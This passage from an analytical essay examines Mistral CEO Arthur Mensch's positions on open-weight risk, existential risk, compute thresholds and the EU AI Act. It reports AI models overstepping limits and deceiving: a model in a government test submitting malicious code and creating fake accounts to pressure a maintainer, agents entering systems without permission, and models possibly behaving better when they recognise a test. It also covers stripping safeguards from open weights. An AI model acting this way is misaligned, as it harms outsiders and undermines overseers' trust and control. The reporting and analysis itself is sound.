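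The same warning applies to all the reassuring results. Participants in the 2023 hackathon lost a lot of time to citations and facts that Llama 2 had made up, but later models make up less. A finding that a 2023 model gave no uplift is still good evidence that publishing that model was safe, and Mistral 7B was a tenth of the size of the model Gopal's team used. But such a finding is poor evidence about a later model such as Mistral Large 4.

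Waiting for more evidence also has limits. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that conclusive proof would be an attack, and that the next best evidence, on foiled attempts, is classified. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to develop biological weapons and made elementary mistakes, some of which a chatbot could now catch. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2%. This is a judgement, though a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a similar figure.

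This evidence doesn't show that open weights add to the danger if closed models are just as helpful. Mensch could reasonably point to Zhang's trial, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of models despite their safeguards, and the main models they used were closed. But closed models have become harder to misuse. According to Wiblin, the British government's best testers now need hours to get past the safeguards, up from minutes. Providers can't add the same protection to weights that people have downloaded.

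### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also protect an open model by removing dangerous material from the training data. Fine-tuning can strip out refusals and expose what a model learned in training, but if the dangerous material was never in the training data, an attacker has to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, nearly the size of Mistral 7B, after filtering out documents about the biology behind potential weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The models still did poorly on the dangerous topics after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, a filtered model can still reason about the missing information if a user pastes it into the conversation or connects the model to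 a search engine.

Moulange considers this the most promising safeguard for open weights but doesn't expect it to last. He estimates that undoing it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, compared with the $200 it took to strip the refusals from Llama 2. But he expects a dollar to buy about ten times as much effective computing power each year, which would cut the cost to thousands of dollars within two years. He wants specialists to spend twelve months trying to build the best safeguards they can for open models. If they fail, he wants the money to go into defences that work whichever model an attacker has used, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

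Filtering training data fits Mensch's principles better than refusals do. Customers' needs differ, as he says, but very few need a model that can explain how to make a pandemic virus. Vaccine researchers do, but a developer could give them supervised access to a separate model. Mistral doesn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the company filters it.

### Mensch on existential risk

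Mensch has become blunter about existential risk since 2024. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, quotes his remarks to the New York Times that spring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs tasks as well as people or better. Mensch called the industry's fascination with AGI "very religious". "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, and as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it.

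In February 2026 Mensch told Le Monde and France Inter that extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "mostly distraction tactics". He argued that the real danger in the near future is AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies issuing the warnings control the tools that could exert this influence (*CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*). By June he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he believed they wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up.

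The comparison with religion is a weak argument. People can check whether a machine can do a given job, and they can think that such systems could be dangerous without believing in a machine god. Mensch himself expected rapid progress. He told Gil in March 2024 that models were already better than people at a few white-collar tasks and that things would look very different in three years.

He has a better case on motives, since a large company can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a small one. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, and Mistral has a commercial interest in people disbelieving this one. The charge also doesn't fit two of the most prominent people giving the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the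 University of Montreal.

### The case for preparing early

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* in October 2023, about two weeks before the No Priors episode. The paper argues that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals with little supervision, but nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its developers intended. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gain money and influence, copy itself and avoid being switched off, because all of these help with almost any goal. Research on preventing this could take many years, so the paper argues that governments and companies should prepare before the danger is visible.

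The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is more cautious. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The report says that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lead them to adopt useless rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared.

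The two sides therefore agree more about the evidence than Mensch's "science fiction" suggests. They disagree mainly about what to do without it. Researchers can study the bioweapons risk in a trial with a comparison group, but they can't run such a trial for the loss of human control. Mensch concludes that regulators should concentrate on problems they can observe, while Bengio and Hinton conclude that if the harm could be enormous and irreversible, uncertainty is itself a reason to prepare. For example, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 80 million deaths.

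Nobody can derive the 1% in that calculation from data, and a large enough imagined harm could justify almost any measure. The calculation makes a much stronger case for precautions that are cheap and useful anyway, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents, than for stopping AI development. But uncertainty alone isn't enough to dismiss the risk altogether. Mensch would need some reason to think the probability is tiny, and he hasn't given one.

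### What misbehaving models show

Researchers can at least look for the behaviour the argument predicts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

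The institute replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when staff asked it separately about such an attack, it often called it harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

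This is good evidence that a leading model will deceive and attack outsiders in some circumstances, and that recognising harm doesn't reliably stop it from causing harm. It isn't evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own or could have stopped people from switching it off. The testers had also removed protections that ordinary users would have faced. Part of the scenario Mensch calls science fiction has therefore happened, but not the part that would make it an existential risk.

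*A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch told CNBC in late September that the American safety debate had been a cover for the "negligence" of some competitors. Several recent incidents supported the charge of negligence. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission that month, and in July Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. But OpenAI had also just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards, which suggests that its safety concerns weren't just marketing.

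In the same interview, Mensch gave a warning similar to what the people he criticises have been saying. He said agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. He added that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for their agents.

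## Compute thresholds, the EU AI Act and European independence

Mensch wants companies to contain their agents, but he has long opposed laws that impose safety requirements on the underlying models. When the No Priors episode appeared, the United States had just adopted such a rule, and the European Union was negotiating several.

### What governments proposed in 2023

On 30 October 2023, ten days before the episode, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report the training and the results of safety tests to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The order did not ban any models or require developers to get a licence.

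The EU's AI Act began as a product-safety law that sorted applications by risk. By autumn 2023 negotiators were arguing over whether it should also cover foundation models, the general models that many applications run on. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models set out the positions that autumn. The European Parliament wanted requirements for all foundation models. Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, wanted two tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". In December the negotiators settled on two tiers, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the upper one.

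Mistral 7B was far below both general thresholds. Mistral didn't disclose how many tokens it trained on, but 2 trillion, the number Meta used for Llama 2, is a reasonable guess. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training would then have taken 6 × 7.3 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1/110 of the EU's threshold and 1/1,100 of the American one. The last column below shows how long each amount of compute would take on the 500 GPUs Mensch described, at 150 trillion operations a second each.

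| | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 500 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2 trillion tokens assumed) | 8.8 × 10²² | 2 weeks |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| US threshold | 10²⁶ | 42 years |

Mistral would have needed about 228 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁵ operations with a model of this size, so the strictest rules would not have applied to the company's first model. They mattered to Mistral because of the models it hoped to build next, and because Mensch objected to regulating models at all.

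### Regulating uses instead of models

Mensch stated his objection a week after the episode, in a post that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on a blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He extended the comparison with programming languages, arguing that people can write malware in C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate C. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that required a new legal approach.

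Mensch thought model developers would still have to work on safety under this approach. If the law holds application makers responsible for safe products, they will choose models that are easy to control, and developers will have to compete on safety. He had already accepted part of that responsibility in October 2023, when he said that companies like Mistral should give application makers the tools to add guardrails, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

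The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that November in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the models are already products. It also argued that application makers can't fix every flaw in a model. If the training data is biased or the model is unreliable, every product built on it has the same problem, and only the developer can govern the data or test the model thoroughly before anyone builds on it. The institute compared arguments like Mensch's to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. People are responsible for what they do with a gun, but limits on making and selling guns can still reduce deaths.

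The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made an economic case for rules on AI models in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), on the legal site Verfassungsblog. Economists who study law often recommend placing a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Hacker thought that was the model developer, because correcting a fault once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand applications. He cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for a model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, and argued that Mistral could afford it.

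For a model that cost €20 million to develop, 1% would be €200,000. That is affordable, but legal work has fixed costs, so the share is probably higher for cheaper models. Stanford CRFM assessed basic disclosure item by item and also judged the cost to be low, but it did not include legal costs. It asked the companies complaining about the burden to say which requirements were especially onerous.

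Hacker and the institute have the stronger argument. Pressure from customers works for faults that customers notice and that hurt their business, such as a chatbot that insults people. An application maker loses nothing when a stranger uses the same weights to plan an attack, so it has little reason to press Mistral to prevent that.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even people who want rules for models can object to using training compute to decide which models the rules cover. Google did so in an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that more compute reliably means a better model only if the architecture, training method and data stay the same, but developers keep improving all three. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in safety if one developer checked its data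 and tested the result while the other did neither. Google preferred to test what a model can do, as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the factory made them.

The paper gave Mistral 7B as an example of a small model that performs surprisingly well. It matched Gopher's MMLU score two years later with about a sixth of Gopher's 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, assuming Mistral 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens. If this trend continues, models with the abilities that worried regulators in 2023 will eventually fall well below any fixed compute threshold. A developer can also get better answers by letting a trained model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute.

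Compute does have practical advantages as a threshold. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, but can't test a model until it exists. Large training runs leave invoices and electricity bills, so a company would struggle to hide one. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold automatically exempts students and small firms. Google's paper conceded that there were hardly any agreed benchmarks for its own alternative.

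Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise that did not rely on compute. It would require disclosure for all commercial models and add stricter duties, such as outside audits and incident reports, for those with a demonstrated impact on society. Regulators might measure that impact by counting users, paying customers or applications. This would be a sensible way to find a biased model that millions of people depend on, but a poor way to find one that could help someone make a weapon, because a model has no users on the day it is released and one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm.

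Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. A lower threshold would catch more small models. Hacker suggested banning the full open release of models trained with more than roughly 10²³ FLOP, or as capable as GPT-3.5, until researchers understood how to build in safety features that users couldn't remove. Mistral 7B would have exceeded the compute limit if it had been trained on 2.3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. A model of that size could do little for an attacker in 2023, so such a ban would have sacrificed most of the benefits of open weights for very little safety.

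### Mistral's lobbying

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly rejected binding rules for foundation models and nearly derailed the AI Act negotiations. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, connected this to the countries' interest in local companies. Germany had Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O handled its lobbying. O had been France's digital economy minister until the previous year and was a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly told O that former ministers should stay out of political activities related to their old portfolio.

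Mistral had an obvious commercial interest in rules for applications rather than models, because those rules would fall mainly on its customers instead of on Mistral. Other small European companies had the opposite interest. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which the institute says represents 45,000 enterprises, wanted requirements on foundation models because its members would otherwise bear the burden of making somebody else's model safe.

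O's connections don't prove that he changed France's position, since Macron's government had its own reasons to want a French AI champion. The three governments also didn't get everything they wanted, since the final law regulates models. Hacker, however, complained that its minimum standards were "a tiger too toothless".

### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk on other grounds, including how many businesses use it, so the Act keeps a little of Stanford's approach.

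All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models above the compute threshold must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and loss of control. The Act exempts open-weight developers from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk or lack a free licence, so a model that Mistral releases for research use alone doesn't qualify. The duty to publish a summary is awkward for Mistral, whose policy is not to communicate about its training datasets.

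President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American threshold lasted less than 15 months. The European one is still law, and Mensch has made his peace with it. In March 2025 he called the AI Act premature and too focused on technology, but said regulation was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, as reported by Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*. He was more worried about Europe's fragmented market. Mistral later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

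Mistral's policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it* now calls on the EU to define clear thresholds for systemic risk, remove overlaps between its digital laws and let companies report through a single portal. The paper objects to how the rules work, whereas in 2023 Mensch rejected the idea of having them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks are not enough.

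The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the office to go further. They point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

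The incidents are a problem for Mensch's position. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Claude models had got into an organisation's systems during a test. A law that covers only uses does little about harm a model causes during its developer's own testing, because there may be no product yet and no application maker to hold responsible. The AI Act may not do much better. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

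The EU has also put its rules for models into force before those for high-risk applications, the reverse of the order Mensch would have chosen. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for applications inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Bans on some harmful uses, such as manipulative systems, already apply.

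### The case for European independence

Mensch had a second reason for wanting Europe to regulate Mistral lightly. He told the Sifted audience in October 2023 that many European organisations "won't be willing to rely on American providers", and called this "a geographical stake" that Mistral was "willing to exploit". These customers want what is usually called AI sovereignty, the ability to run and control the AI they depend on without a foreign supplier's permission.

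This argument became much more concrete in June 2026 than it was in 2023, when it could sound like marketing. On 2 June the White House issued an order inviting developers to show the government advanced models up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, which Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls a "de facto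 global shutdown".

Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concluded that the United States now licenses models in practice. A European company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access for 19 days because of a decision in Washington that it could neither foresee nor appeal. The episode is the best evidence so far for Mensch's warning. It is also a useful comparison for anyone who finds the AI Act burdensome, because developers can at least use a published threshold to work out in advance which rules apply.

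Running an open-weight model on its own machines would have protected that company, but the model wouldn't have had to be European. Since August 2026, Mistral has offered customers GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Mistral's infrastructure, as it announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The shutdown is therefore a stronger argument for open weights and local computers than for Mistral's own models. A European developer still matters in the long run, because Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights.

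### Mistral's plans and its American partners

Mensch has also made an economic argument for independence. In a June 2026 interview with CNBC's Arjun Kharpal, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, he estimated that AI spending could reach about 10% of wages. European wages are around 9 trillion, so he expected spending of about a trillion within five years, and said Europe couldn't afford a trade deficit of that size. He had warned French legislators that Europe had two years to build its own infrastructure or risk becoming a "vassal state". His conclusion about the deficit depends on the 10%, which is his own guess. He also said that Europe already pays American companies 250 billion a year for digital services, which supports having an alternative without relying on a forecast.

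Mistral's policy paper proposes a fast-track visa for AI specialists, with a decision in 15 working days, and 500 doctorates a year split between universities and companies. It also calls on Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI", which would mean more customers for Mistral.

Mistral is putting €4 billion into data centres in France and Sweden, aiming for 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large organisations have committed to buy some of this capacity for around five years, with no early exit, but that almost none of the gigawatt exists yet. One of the five, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, led Mistral's 2025 funding round, and another, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state institution, so the commitments are weaker evidence of demand than they would be from five unconnected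 customers.

These plans also change Mistral's position under the AI Act. As a rough estimate, if each chip needs three kilowatts with cooling and performs a quadrillion operations a second, 200 megawatts would power enough chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under two days. Mistral would then no longer stay below the threshold, which looked four years away in 2023.

American companies are involved at every stage. Newsio's *Microsoft invests in Europe's Mistral AI to expand beyond OpenAI* (2024) reported that Microsoft invested in Mistral in February 2024, less than three months after the AI Act deal, and began offering Mistral's models on its Azure cloud. Nvidia and a16z are also investors. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to a multibillion-dollar deal to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity. According to Stanciuc's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar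 deal* (2026), Microsoft took no new shares, which matters because the EU had earlier examined the relationship on antitrust grounds.

The sovereignty claim still has some substance. Microsoft is buying computing power from Mistral, so it can't shut down Mistral's data centres the way Anthropic shut down Fable 5. If Microsoft left, Mistral would lose money, but its customers would keep their models. The more gradual risk is that Mistral may come to depend on one very large buyer and start to put that buyer's needs first. A European ministry also can't use capacity that Microsoft is using.

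Chips are the bigger weakness. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest processors, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Mensch told Kharpal that relying on foreign chips is "not that much of a problem", because the supply chain is so intertwined. Nvidia designs the chips, but factories in Taiwan make them with machines from ASML, so Europe has some leverage. He wants to build up European cloud services first, and hopes their demand will eventually persuade a chipmaker to open a factory in Europe. If the United States cut off sales before then, the chips already in Mistral's data centres would keep working, but the company would struggle to equip new ones.
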